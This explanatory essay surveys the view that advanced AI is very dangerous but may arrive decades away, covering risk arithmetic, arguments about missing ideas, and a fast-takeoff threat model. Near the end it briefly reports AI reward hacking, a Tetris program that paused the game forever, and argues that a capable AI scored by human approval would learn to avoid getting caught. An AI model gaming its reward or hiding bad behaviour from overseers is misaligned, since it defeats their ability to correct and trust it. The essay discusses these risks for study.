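# Expecting severe harm from AI, but not soon: the arguments, the bottlenecks and the effect on urgency

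## What it means to expect severe harm from AI, but late

Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely advanced AI is to lead to catastrophe and, separately, about how soon it will arrive. Some think that nobody yet knows how to build an AI that could take control of the world from people, that finding out may take decades, and that building one will probably lead to disaster.

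"Advanced AI" can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly all the intellectual work people do; superintelligence (ASI), which is far better than people in essentially every domain; or transformative AI, which changes the world on a very large scale. The feared catastrophe is usually existential, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Most of the worry concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what its makers intend.

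A person's timeline is the set of probabilities they assign to possible arrival dates for advanced AI. People often shorten it to the median, the year by which they think arrival is as likely as not. A risk estimate is the probability of a specific catastrophe by a specific date. In conversation, people call it "p(doom)" and often leave out the date.

### Two questions, four positions

Public debate tends to treat people who doubt that dangerous AI will arrive soon as if they doubted that AI is dangerous. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, complained about this in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023). One of his examples was Sarah Constantin's essay "Why I am not an AI doomer". Constantin agreed that AGI is possible, that by default it kills everyone, and that making an AI value human life is hard and perhaps impossible. Byrnes thought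 she should have picked a different title, since she disputed only that enlarging the language models of the day would soon produce AGI.

The questions are easy enough to separate in practice. The interview study *Big Picture AI Safety* asked for the date of the first human-level AI and, separately, for the probability of an existential catastrophe. The answers can combine in four ways.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the interview show *Doom Debates*, argued before an audience in Berkeley that AI will likely drive humanity extinct. His first premise was "Godlike ASI is coming soon" (Shapira, 2026, *Will AI actually destroy humanity*).

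Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur turned brain theorist, is an example of soon and low. Byrnes described his pitch of about 2019 in Shapira's interview *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment* (2025): Hawkins was well on his way to understanding the brain's learning algorithm, would build AGI with it, and expected the outcome to be wonderful. (This is a critic's retelling.)

The blogger Venkatesh Rao, discussed in Byrnes's essay, is an example of the late and low position. Rao argued that a language model trained on internet text will never be a powerful agent, though an AI with a robot body might be, and he thought this was more or less enough to dismiss the whole worry. He fits the label loosely, since he says what language models lack but gives no date. Byrnes replied that people will obviously build AI with robot bodies sooner or later, so somebody still has to ask whether it would be dangerous.

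The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes the opposite inference from Rao's. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he put his median estimate for AGI's arrival near 2075 and also wrote, "If AGI comes, everyone dies." The subject here is that combination of late arrival and high risk.

Someone can also hold a high risk estimate and decline to give a date. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, claims no special knowledge of the timing but still urges humanity to react soon.

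The two questions affect each other. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* argues that disagreement about risk is "secretly still mostly about timelines", because many people who expect AGI soon but aren't worried also expect the world to change slowly after it arrives.

### Adding up the risk

Divide the future into periods that do not overlap. For each one, take the chance that AGI arrives in that period and multiply it by the conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe given that AGI arrives then. The total risk is the sum:

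total risk = (chance of arrival in period 1 × risk if it arrives in period 1) + (chance of arrival in period 2 × risk if it arrives in period 2) + … and so on through the last period.

If AGI never arrives, that possibility adds nothing.

The forecaster Eli Lifland published numbers that fit this formula. In *Forecasting thread*, in September 2022, he asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how the level of risk varies with the arrival date, and posted his own answer, which he marked as exploratory. The first three columns below are his, and the last two follow from them by multiplication and addition.

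| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Risk if it arrives then | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80% | 5.45% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40% | 20.85% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50% | 33.35% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10% | 50.45% |

The total is 50.45 per cent, close to the "~50%" that Lifland gave before doing the sum. He put 63 per cent of the arrival probability after 2040, and those later periods account for 29.6 of the 50.45 points. More than half of the risk he estimated in 2022 therefore came from AI arriving at least 18 years later.

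These numbers are an old illustration, not a current forecast, and the first period is already over. A reader commenting on *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, recalled that Lifland's median was 2031 by the time he helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress.

The column of conditional risks matters most for the late-and-high view. Lifland's estimates fall only from 65 to 45 per cent as AGI arrives later, so even someone certain that AGI is more than forty years away would put the chance of catastrophe at 45 per cent. He explained this small decline by considering how things could go well. He gave 10 per cent to alignment turning out fairly easy, where extra time matters little, and 20 per cent to hard technical work succeeding mostly by itself, where he thought time helps most. He gave the last 20 per cent to technical work with strong help from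 governments and coordination. He was unsure whether delay helps or hurts in that case, since the companies then in the lead might care less about alignment.

In other forecasts, the risk falls much more steeply the later AGI arrives. The forecasting site Metaculus put much the same question to its users in *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on…* (2022). Their forecasts are 50 per cent if AGI arrives before 2030, 28 per cent for the 2030s, 16 per cent for 2040 to 2059 and 15 per cent for 2060 to 2099. Replacing Lifland's conditional risks with these, while keeping his arrival chances, lowers the total to about 22 per cent. (The match is rough because the Metaculus periods stop at 2099 and his last one is open-ended.) On these numbers, a late arrival is reassuring. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, likewise argues that delaying superintelligence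 could lower existential risk. So someone who expects AGI late and still expects disaster needs an argument that the conditional risk stays high, in addition to any argument that AGI is far away.

### What the percentage and the date refer to

The running total in the table shows why a risk estimate needs an end date. On Lifland's figures, the chance of catastrophe from AGI that arrives by 2040 is about 21 per cent, while the chance over all time is about 50 per cent. Both figures come from the same set of beliefs. For AGI that arrives by 2100, the chance is between 33 and 50 per cent; the table does not divide up the years after 2060, so the figure cannot be narrowed further. These dates are for the arrival of AGI, and the catastrophe itself could come some years later.

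The gap between the risk by 2100 and the risk over all time is widest for people who expect AGI late. Someone who is sure that AGI will eventually arrive and kill everyone, but sees a 50 per cent chance that it arrives after 2100, would put the risk by 2100 at no more than 50 per cent and the risk over all time at 100 per cent. A low estimate for 2100 can come from doubting that AGI will arrive by then or from doubting that it is dangerous, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

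Asked for his p(doom) in a 2025 interview, Byrnes said "90% or something", adding that he had more or less made the number up. He explained a little later that he meant AI in his lifetime, not language models next year. He gave the same figure in early 2026, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, again warning that it needs all sorts of caveats. A listener who heard only the figure could easily have thought he expected disaster soon.

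A probability with an end date can also be ambiguous because, as Lohn (2026) points out in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the same number can stand for very different states of knowledge. Lohn splits a person's view into certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. An estimate of 25 per cent could mean shares of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, from a person who thinks the evidence settles the odds. It could equally mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, from a person who has almost no evidence and thinks the little there is favours no catastrophe by three to one. Estimates about AI of an unknown design, several decades from now, are presumably closer to the second case, which is a reason to give more weight to the arguments behind them than to the numbers.

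Dates have a similar problem, because people use "AGI" to mean different things. One reader of Lifland's thread asked which definition he was using, and the thread contains no reply. In 2026 Ord collected several forecasts and their definitions in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Those are different events, so the fifteen-year gap does not measure how much the two men disagree. Some of the gap does reflect disagreement, since in 2023 both men forecast when AI would be able to replace 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, and their medians were still far apart.

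Byrnes sets a harder test in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he says existing AI is not AGI because it cannot write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. At the other extreme, a February 2026 article in *Nature*, mentioned by Ord, argued that frontier AI already counts as AGI. A person who accepts the *Nature* definition and one who accepts Byrnes's could agree on everything existing systems can do and still give arrival dates for AGI that are decades apart.

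Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A commenter objected that nobody could tell when AI had met this definition. Ord agreed that it was vague but kept it because he wants to know the deadline by which alignment has to work. If he forecast a measurable milestone instead, such as the one based on 99 per cent of remote jobs, he would still have to forecast the time from that milestone to the deadline. The milestone would also depend on the last 1 per cent of jobs, some of which people might reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. His reasoning seems right for planning, though his definition makes the forecast harder to score.

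The timelines people call "long" have also become much shorter. Benson-Tilsen's median in July 2023 was about 2075, while Ord's was 2038 in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), recorded that July. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Toner (2025) observed that both industry leaders and traditional sceptics expected human-level AI in three to twenty years.

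### How a large language model is made

Most arguments for a late date are about what large language models (LLMs) lack, so it helps to know how companies make them. An LLM is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers plus a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output.

The first and broadest stage is pretraining. Engineers gather an enormous amount of mostly human-written text and cut it into tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word on average. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the network can continue almost any kind of text, and to do that well it must have learned a great deal about grammar, facts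 and common patterns of reasoning.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. In one form, people give a thumbs up or a thumbs down to the model's answers, a second network learns to predict those ratings, and the predicted rating becomes the score. In another, the model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, a computer checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct attempts. Ord credits this form with the recent leaps in mathematics and coding, and notes that few other activities can be checked this way. He says an AI learning to run a café at a profit by this method would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Once training ends, the model's numbers normally stay fixed while people use it.

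AI progress depends on three inputs: data, compute and ideas. Data means the text for pretraining and the scored tasks for reinforcement learning. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and it depends on chips, electricity and money. Ideas are the methods, such as how the network is designed and scored. Better ideas can let a model reach the same performance with less compute or data.

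Each input could be a bottleneck, meaning that its slow growth would limit progress however fast the others grow. Ord doubts that data and compute can keep growing as they have. Each year's new books and scientific papers add little to what people have already written, and part of the early growth in compute came from companies redirecting existing chip capacity to AI, which they cannot do forever. Benson-Tilsen's doubts are about ideas. He accepts that AGI would be likely soon if all the necessary inputs were growing fast, but he thinks the supply of people doing deep original work on intelligence is growing only somewhat.

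A shortage of data or chips should visibly slow the progress of LLMs, but a missing idea might not. LLMs could keep getting better at what they already do well while AGI stayed out of reach, and somebody could then have the idea in any year. Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes both rest their case mainly on missing ideas, and both give very wide ranges of dates.

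## Arguments that current AI lacks ideas it needs

Benson-Tilsen published *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* in July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, when many of the people he talked to expected AGI soon. He gave it a 3 to 10 per cent chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40 to 45 per cent over the 45 or so years after that, with a median of roughly 2075. He left the rest of the probability in a long tail, because civilisation might collapse, AGI might be extremely hard to make, or people might agree to hold off for a long time, which he thought only barely possible. He called these estimates "butt-numbers" and wrote that he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI would take, except that people didn't seem to be there yet.

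### Ideas that have to come in order

Benson-Tilsen expects people to make the first AGI by combining a number of significant ideas about intelligence. Some already exist, such as search, probability distributions and gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. He thinks, "though not super strongly", that others are still missing. In his view, such ideas come mainly from the few people who do deep original thinking about intelligence, and many must come in order because one insight prepares the way for the next. More money and staff therefore help very little.

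The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that AI developers were increasing their compute about four times as fast as they had for most of the field's history. If AGI needs some unknown amount of compute, this faster growth makes developers likelier to reach that amount in any given year. Benson-Tilsen objects that AGI also needs deep original thinking, which isn't growing nearly as fast. Many newcomers to the field scale up, apply or vary existing ideas, and they tend to work on the same things, so ten times as many researchers will not have ten times as many ideas.

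Shulman also describes a way to get AGI without most of the ideas. With enough compute, somebody could simulate evolution on an enormous scale until it produced an intelligent creature. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees that this would work eventually, but he expects the creatures in the first attempts to barely get beyond what the programmers gave them. Shortcuts that reduce the compute needed would probably also remove some of what made real evolution productive, and fixing that would take either new ideas or far more compute.

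Other people told Benson-Tilsen that the old obstacles to AGI had gone, so it could now arrive at any time. He replied that a bridge doesn't hold weight just because nothing prevents it from doing so; somebody has to do the engineering. Kokotajlo objected that things that grow do tend to succeed unless something blocks them, and that animal breeders get results without understanding how the animals work inside. Benson-Tilsen answered that breeders start with animals that evolution has already refined, whereas AI developers have no such starting point. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if they were tinkering with copies of human brains in software. He more or less agrees that, with so many people trying, one of them will find whatever ideas are missing, but he thinks this doesn't tell us when.

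A more specific argument is that AI lacks one ingredient, such as memory, continual learning or self-play, and that AGI will follow once it is added. Self-play means training an AI against copies of itself, which gives it an endless supply of opponents that improve as it does. AlphaZero mastered chess and Go this way. Benson-Tilsen argues that a useful version of an idea is rarely its most powerful one. Evolution and children at play also generate their own challenges, but in a much richer way than a program playing a board game against itself. He thinks a paper that gets some version of self-play to work should change a forecast only a little.

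His evidence that LLMs in particular lack something is partly about how people judge them. If a person talks fluently about an area of mathematics, listeners can infer that the person understands the objects involved and could recognise them in an unfamiliar setting. He thinks this inference fails for LLMs, because companies optimise them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by examples. The abilities that would reveal real understanding take a long time to exercise and are hard to score, so they come up less often. This is a fair warning about tests, but it doesn't show how large the gap is.

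By 2025 he was defending a weaker claim than his median. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an exchange with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, he set out to argue only that AGI "isn't extremely likely to come in <10 years". Demski put about 50 per cent on an AI that improves itself rapidly and without limit by 2029. (Demski was frank about how soft this was: over the past few years his median had moved between single-digit years and decades, depending on whom he had talked to most recently.)

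Benson-Tilsen described the missing ability as getting ideas "originarily", meaning coming up with them oneself, even if somebody else had them before. A child works out what a chair is largely alone and attaches the word later. He said LLMs don't learn like this, and he connected this with their need for huge amounts of data and their poor results on truly new tasks. Similarly, Demski had seen an LLM explain category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with no flaw he could find, then make basic mistakes when he asked a question that wasn't quite like the textbook examples.

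Demski still expected the gap to close. He agreed that pretraining alone can't take a model much beyond what people write. But companies had already changed their training methods twice, adding human ratings in 2022 and automatically checked tasks in 2024, and he thought each change had raised the limit on what models can do. Mateusz, who attended a live debate between the two men, suggested that human intelligence may rely on many specific things, so that engineers fix one shortcoming only to meet another. Demski answered that developers can fail and try again as often as they like, and that models with gaps may still become good enough to take over the research. Unlimited retries are a good answer to many small gaps, but they help with one large gap only if some person or AI can have the idea that closes it.

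### A ceiling on imitation

Byrnes also thinks that something is missing, but he expects it to be fairly simple. His evidence in *Foom & Doom 1* is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and learns from experience. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the rather small genome, and not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet this one design, without modification, enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets. So an algorithm that can reach general intelligence exists, but nobody knows how it works. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers of the cortex do.

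The brain shows that another algorithm is possible, but not that LLMs can't reach the same abilities in a different way. Byrnes believes they can't, but writes that he won't argue for this in the essay. He comes closest when he discusses the source of an LLM's abilities. He thinks they come almost entirely from imitating human text, which produces impressive results quickly but has a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. Children, by contrast, create a grammatical language when they grow up without hearing or seeing one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language. An LLM trained without any grammatical text would never start producing it.

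Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which doesn't require human text. If the newest abilities come from it, models may no longer be limited by what human text can teach them. Byrnes (2026), in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, argued that these abilities still come mostly from imitation. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get back a single score. He roughly estimated that even if half of all training compute went on reinforcement learning, that half might supply 0.01 per cent of the information the model takes in. He also cited the working notes that models write while they solve a problem. The score generally doesn't depend on how the notes are written, so strong reinforcement learning should make them drift towards gibberish, but people can still mostly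 read them.

One reader objected that some information matters far more than the rest, since a model needs its general habits of reasoning but can do without knowing which pastry a certain bakery is famous for. Another asked why companies would spend a fifth of their compute on something so inefficient. Byrnes answered that reinforcement learning makes a small change that greatly improves the things companies care about. He also reworded a heading so that it compares how much information the two methods convey, rather than how much they contribute to the model's capabilities. This is a real concession, because it means the 0.01 per cent figure doesn't measure how much ability would be lost without reinforcement learning.

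In the comments, Byrnes gives the example of a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10 per cent of the time will solve it about once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If reinforcement learning raises the chance for each step to 95 per cent, the model will solve the whole problem about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). Byrnes uses the example to argue that nothing really new has appeared, since the model could already take every step. Someone who expects AGI soon could use it to argue that a model can go from useless to useful on long tasks without any new idea.

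Byrnes compares LLM training with that of AlphaZero, which started from scratch and surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of 72 hours. He sees nothing on that scale in LLM training, where the model absorbs what people have built and reinforcement learning then adjusts it a little. He still holds that people can do a kind of "figuring things out", especially over long periods, that LLMs can't do, "not now and not ever". He admits that he finds it tricky to turn this into concrete predictions about what future LLMs will fail to do. That makes the claim hard to test, so an impressive new result will rarely settle the matter for him or his critics.

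His dates rest more on judgement than on any of these arguments. In June 2025 he gave "probably 5 to 25 years" until the next paradigm, or roughly 2030 to 2050, and he expects superintelligence at most about two years after the new method first looks relevant. He answers readers who think this is too soon by pointing out that the field went from no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that a new paradigm would not be delayed by the need to build giant data centres. He tells those who think it is too late that valuable ideas, such as wheels on suitcases, sometimes go unnoticed for years. He also doubts, from what he can see of the research, that anyone will get there in under five years.

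### Breakthroughs and years on the job

Ord is less sure than Byrnes that anything fundamental is missing, and his range of dates is wider. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80 per cent interval from about three years to more than a hundred years away. Some of the delay he allows for is political. He sees at least a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI will not arrive by 2040 because people choose to hold off, through a moratorium or treaty. He is forecasting when such systems will exist, and he worries that many other forecasters only estimate when companies could build them.

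The technical part of Ord's case depends on what AI research consists of. It may be mostly hill climbing, in which researchers repeatedly make small changes to the existing design and keep the ones that help. Growth could then be explosive, and Ord says he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months. But research may instead need rare creative ideas. The episode summary, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, gives two examples, connectionism (which tries to build intelligence out of networks of simple units) and the view of intelligence as a form of compression. If more scaling hasn't produced extremely powerful AI by 2030 or 2035, Ord would take that as a hint that AGI needs research breakthroughs.

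MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the past decade's gain in training efficiency came from innovations that help more as developers use more compute. Most of the individual innovations tested gave small improvements that stayed the same at any scale. Together, these raised efficiency by a factor of less than ten, which is under a tenth of the total improvement. Part of what looks like a stream of clever improvements may therefore be growth in compute. Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) starts from three estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. In a later note, he said it was somewhat misleading to describe this progress, as people usually do, as a long tail of improvements that adds up over many years. These findings lend some support to Ord's doubts about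 hill climbing, but they concern the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, and an ability that no model has yet could follow a different pattern.

Ord also expects more gaps because people have so often thought they had found the last one. Chess once looked like a task that only a fully intelligent machine could master. Programs mastered it but couldn't understand English, and when they later mastered Go, they still couldn't speak English fluently. Ord used to feel that AGI was one more benchmark away, and now wonders whether it could be ten away. He expects the same pattern in mathematics, where separate abilities are needed to prove a given statement, to choose which of the infinitely many statements are worth proving, and to invent a new field, as Claude Shannon did with information theory. In July 2026 he thought AI had started on proofs but hadn't shown the creativity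 to invent fields, though he allowed that this might take only another year.

Ord adds a delay that better ideas might not remove. The idea came from an article by Tom Reed, a host at 80,000 Hours, who argued that an AI can't improve itself to superintelligence inside a data centre because many skills require practice in the world. The article frustrated Ord at first, since he saw no reason why such an AI couldn't become extremely intelligent. But it would be like a brilliant new graduate. It might be the best applicant in any profession and still have to apply for entry-level jobs, because nobody would give it a company like Apple to run. Ord guesses that getting from there to senior-level work could take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job.

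Ord suggested that thousands of copies of an AI could get around this by pooling their experience. He said this works for learning about rare clients, but not for learning about an event that happens once in ten years and hasn't happened yet. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that companies could record how their employees work, and that an AI with a good enough internal model of the world could practise in simulation. Ord agreed that these approaches might help, and thought substantial delays were possible but by no means certain.

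This last delay seems to matter more for the economy than for safety. Ord's median is for the date by which alignment has to work, and an AI could presumably become dangerous while companies still thought it too inexperienced to run them.

### How long a new paradigm might take

Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that even if AGI needs a new paradigm, this is a poor reason to expect a long delay. He first asks how new the paradigm has to be. The human brain is a neural network, so AGI will very likely use neural networks, and probably deep learning, the modern way of training networks with many layers. Critics of LLMs such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually think the field went wrong with the transformer, the 2017 network design behind LLMs. On their view, AGI may need one more idea about as big as the transformer, or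 at most as big as deep learning.

To guess when that idea will come, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old, so he expects an equally big idea in nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so he expects an idea as big as that in 16 years. He puts the chance of the first at 25 per cent within three years, and the chance of the second at 25 per cent within five. He notes that three to five years is also about how long people who believe in LLMs expect AGI to take.

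All four numbers follow from one assumption, that today is a random moment in the gap between the last breakthrough and the next. Call the years since the last breakthrough *a* and the years until the next one *T*. The whole gap lasts *a* + *T* years, and the share of it already behind us is *a*/(*a* + *T*). If today is a random moment, that share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait is longer than *t* years exactly when the share is below *a*/(*a* + *t*), so

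chance that the wait is longer than *t* = *a* / (*a* + *t*).

This chance is one half when *t* = *a*, so the median wait equals the time since the last breakthrough. It is three quarters when *t* = *a*/3, so the wait has a one in four chance of being shorter than a third of that time. The table applies the formula to three landmarks from Alexander's list, counting from 2026.

| Breakthrough as big as | Years since | 25% chance it takes less than | Median wait | 25% chance it takes more than | 10% chance it takes more than |
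|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years | 81 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years | 144 years |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years | 531 years |

Alexander draws only on the short waits, but the same formula also gives a lot of weight to long ones. It implies a 10 per cent chance of waiting 81 years or more, even for an idea as big as the transformer. The resulting spread looks quite like Ord's but is wider than Byrnes's. Byrnes says the wait will "probably" be 5 to 25 years, which should mean a chance of more than half. The formula puts the chance at only about 37 per cent, whether one counts from the transformer or from deep learning.

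The answer also depends heavily on which row applies. LeCun and Marcus would choose one of the first two. For someone who thinks the missing idea is as basic as the multi-layer network, the same formula gives a median of 59 years, which is later than Benson-Tilsen's. The rule doesn't show which row to choose, because the size of an idea can't be measured before someone has it.

Alexander considers whether the next breakthrough might take longer than the rule suggests, since researchers may already have found the easy ideas. He replies that fields also attract more researchers as they age, and that the two effects roughly cancel. He adds that AI research has grown so fast that the rule is more of an upper bound on the time needed. Benson-Tilsen would dispute this, because he doubts that more researchers means more of the thinking that counts. They disagree about how ideas arise, and the rule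 can't resolve that.

A new paradigm might also need years of development before it became useful. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up, and now have enough compute to scale a new method almost at once. Byrnes expects a new method to need very little compute. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* objected that the core of a modern LLM would fit in a 30-page guide, yet it still took many years of research to get from there to current models.

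In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also makes the case for ignoring the issue and extrapolating from LLMs. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the leading companies try alternatives they already have, after which progress resumes from where it stopped. His prediction depends on one of those alternatives working. Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes both think the necessary idea may not exist yet in any usable form, in which case the confusion would last until someone came up with it.

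### Several missing ideas

The waiting-time formula covers a single breakthrough, but Benson-Tilsen expects several. In his 2023 essay he suggested modelling the arrival date with a mixture of Erlang distributions, which describe the total waiting time for a number of steps that must happen in sequence. He didn't calculate any figures, but a simple version shows how the number of steps affects the wait.

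Take Alexander's nine years as the median wait for each idea, and assume that the chance of finding it is the same every year, about 7.4 per cent. (Under Lindy's Law the yearly chance would fall as the wait went on.) Assume too that nobody can begin looking for one idea until the previous one is known. The chance that *k* ideas take longer than *t* years is then

e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!],

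where λ is 0.077, the natural logarithm of 2 divided by nine.

| Missing ideas | All found within 10 years | All found within 15 years | Median wait for the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 69% | 9 years |
| 2 | 18% | 32% | 22 years |
| 3 | 4% | 11% | 35 years |
| 4 | 1% | 3% | 48 years |

Benson-Tilsen estimated a 3 to 10 per cent chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years, with a median arrival about 52 years away. Someone who accepts Alexander's figure for each breakthrough would get similar estimates by assuming that AGI needs three or four breakthroughs, one after another.

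Whether the missing ideas must be found one after another matters almost as much as how many there are. If researchers could look for all four ideas at the same time, the median wait for the last one would drop from 48 years to 24. Nobody has good evidence on either question. Benson-Tilsen himself wrote that he didn't know how many insights were left and that AGI might be only a couple of decades away.

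### Whether LLMs could find the missing idea

All of these waiting times assume that people do most of the searching for new ideas. But many who expect AGI soon think that if a new paradigm is necessary, LLM agents working as researchers will discover it, so the shortcomings of LLMs will cause only a short delay. Demski's remark about AI taking over the game of whack-a-mole is one form of this argument, and Alexander also expects AI research to speed up once AIs can contribute.

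Byrnes gives two replies in *Foom & Doom 1*. First, he disagrees with the prediction, because he expects LLMs to be useful in the way that Google and programming libraries are, without ever becoming independent researchers. Second, he isn't sure he would care if he were wrong, since his concern is what happens after the new paradigm arrives. The second reply makes sense for someone worried about the danger, but it concedes the point about timing, because the new paradigm might well come sooner than his five years if LLMs could find it by themselves.

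In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord says that programmers know what they want and type it in, whereas researchers don't know which change to the architecture will solve a long-standing problem. In July 2026 he saw little evidence that AI could do that kind of research. He thought that even if AI made programming instantaneous, the arrival date of advanced AI might not change all that much.

By then AI had produced original mathematics. An OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In the same interview Ord called the result impressive and noted that it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. But the conjecture was a precise statement, whereas nobody can state in advance what a new learning algorithm should look like.

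An AI could still try out candidates and see which ones learn. If human-level AI needs as little compute as Byrnes believes, roughly one gaming graphics card, each trial would need little compute and LLM agents could run enormous numbers of them, which would seem to favour an early discovery. But Byrnes also thinks that most of the work comes before a new paradigm can do anything impressive. If so, nearly all of those trials, including the ones that were close to working, would look like failures.

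## Arguments that the danger stays high however late advanced AI arrives

Byrnes expects a new paradigm to look like a failure until shortly before it works, so the possibility that it may come late does little to reassure him. If nobody can recognise the dangerous method in advance, people get no practice with it and could be about as unprepared in 2045 as in 2030.

### A cheap method and a short takeoff

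The argument in *Foom & Doom 1* begins with Byrnes's guess that a human-level AI of the new kind would need about a thousandth of the compute that companies were using to train LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so this would be about 2 × 10²². One commenter put the price of 3 × 10²³ operations at roughly $200,000 in 2025, so Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000. He bases the guess on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the essay. Another commenter doubted that one or two graphics cards could do anything dangerous, because the brain depends on moving information among a vast number of connections, which graphics cards do much less well than arithmetic.

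Byrnes also expects the last stretch of research to be short. He thinks that once the new paradigm does anything impressive, it might need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. In the scenario *AI 2027*, as Byrnes reads it, LLMs take millions of person-years to make the same progress.

He attributes the difference to a limit on how capable an AI can become by imitating people. A brain-like AI, his term for the new kind, would have to reach human understanding without copying people, and an algorithm that could do that could presumably go further with more training. Its makers could also enlarge it, speed it up and copy it.

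Byrnes argues that anyone who expects a slow takeoff has to name what would slow it. That obstacle would have to keep the AI short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, while still letting it look like a promising route to AGI. Byrnes can't think of anything that fits. If developers did get stuck, they could search for the missing tricks in about 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

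He expects takeoff to last two years at most because it would take little compute and little research. In the fastest case, a system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within a single training run. A group with a long lead that kept its work secret could choose to go slowly, but he thinks this would gain months at best. The developers would probably still be experimenting, with no customers and little need for any, so the public would never see weaker versions cause smaller accidents.

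Governments would have little they could regulate. They can find a handful of giant data centres, but Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and groups around the world to be capable of training such a system once the method is known. Researchers would discover the method by experimenting with small models and publishing the results, and he thinks it very unlikely that any government will restrict that work. Campaigns against LLMs may help these researchers, because they can truthfully say that they also dislike LLMs.

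On this account, delay makes some things worse, because the world will have more and better chips when AGI arrives. Byrnes expects enough of them to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that a new method could use the compute already built for LLMs, which raises the same worry. Byrnes would still prefer AGI to come later, because he thinks people are nowhere near ready to align it.

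### Why the new AI would not share its makers' goals

In a second essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that such an AI would be misaligned by default. He starts by agreeing that the LLMs of the time mostly seemed nice, which reassures many of his colleagues. He thinks most of this niceness was genuine, because kindness in human writing is usually sincere and an LLM trained to continue that writing picks it up.

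A brain-like AI wouldn't copy people in this way. Byrnes imagines somebody with no social instincts watching a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that the man wants ice cream and that queueing gets it, but this doesn't make the observer want to queue unless he already wanted ice cream. An AI that learned about people as this observer does could understand them very well and still treat them as one more mechanism to exploit.

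The AI's own wants would come from its reward function, the code that scores what it does. Such code often rewards something its programmers didn't intend. One game-playing program, for example, avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game indefinitely. Scoring the AI by whether people approve of its behaviour would reward it equally for not doing bad things and for not getting caught doing them, and Byrnes expects a capable AI to learn to avoid getting caught.

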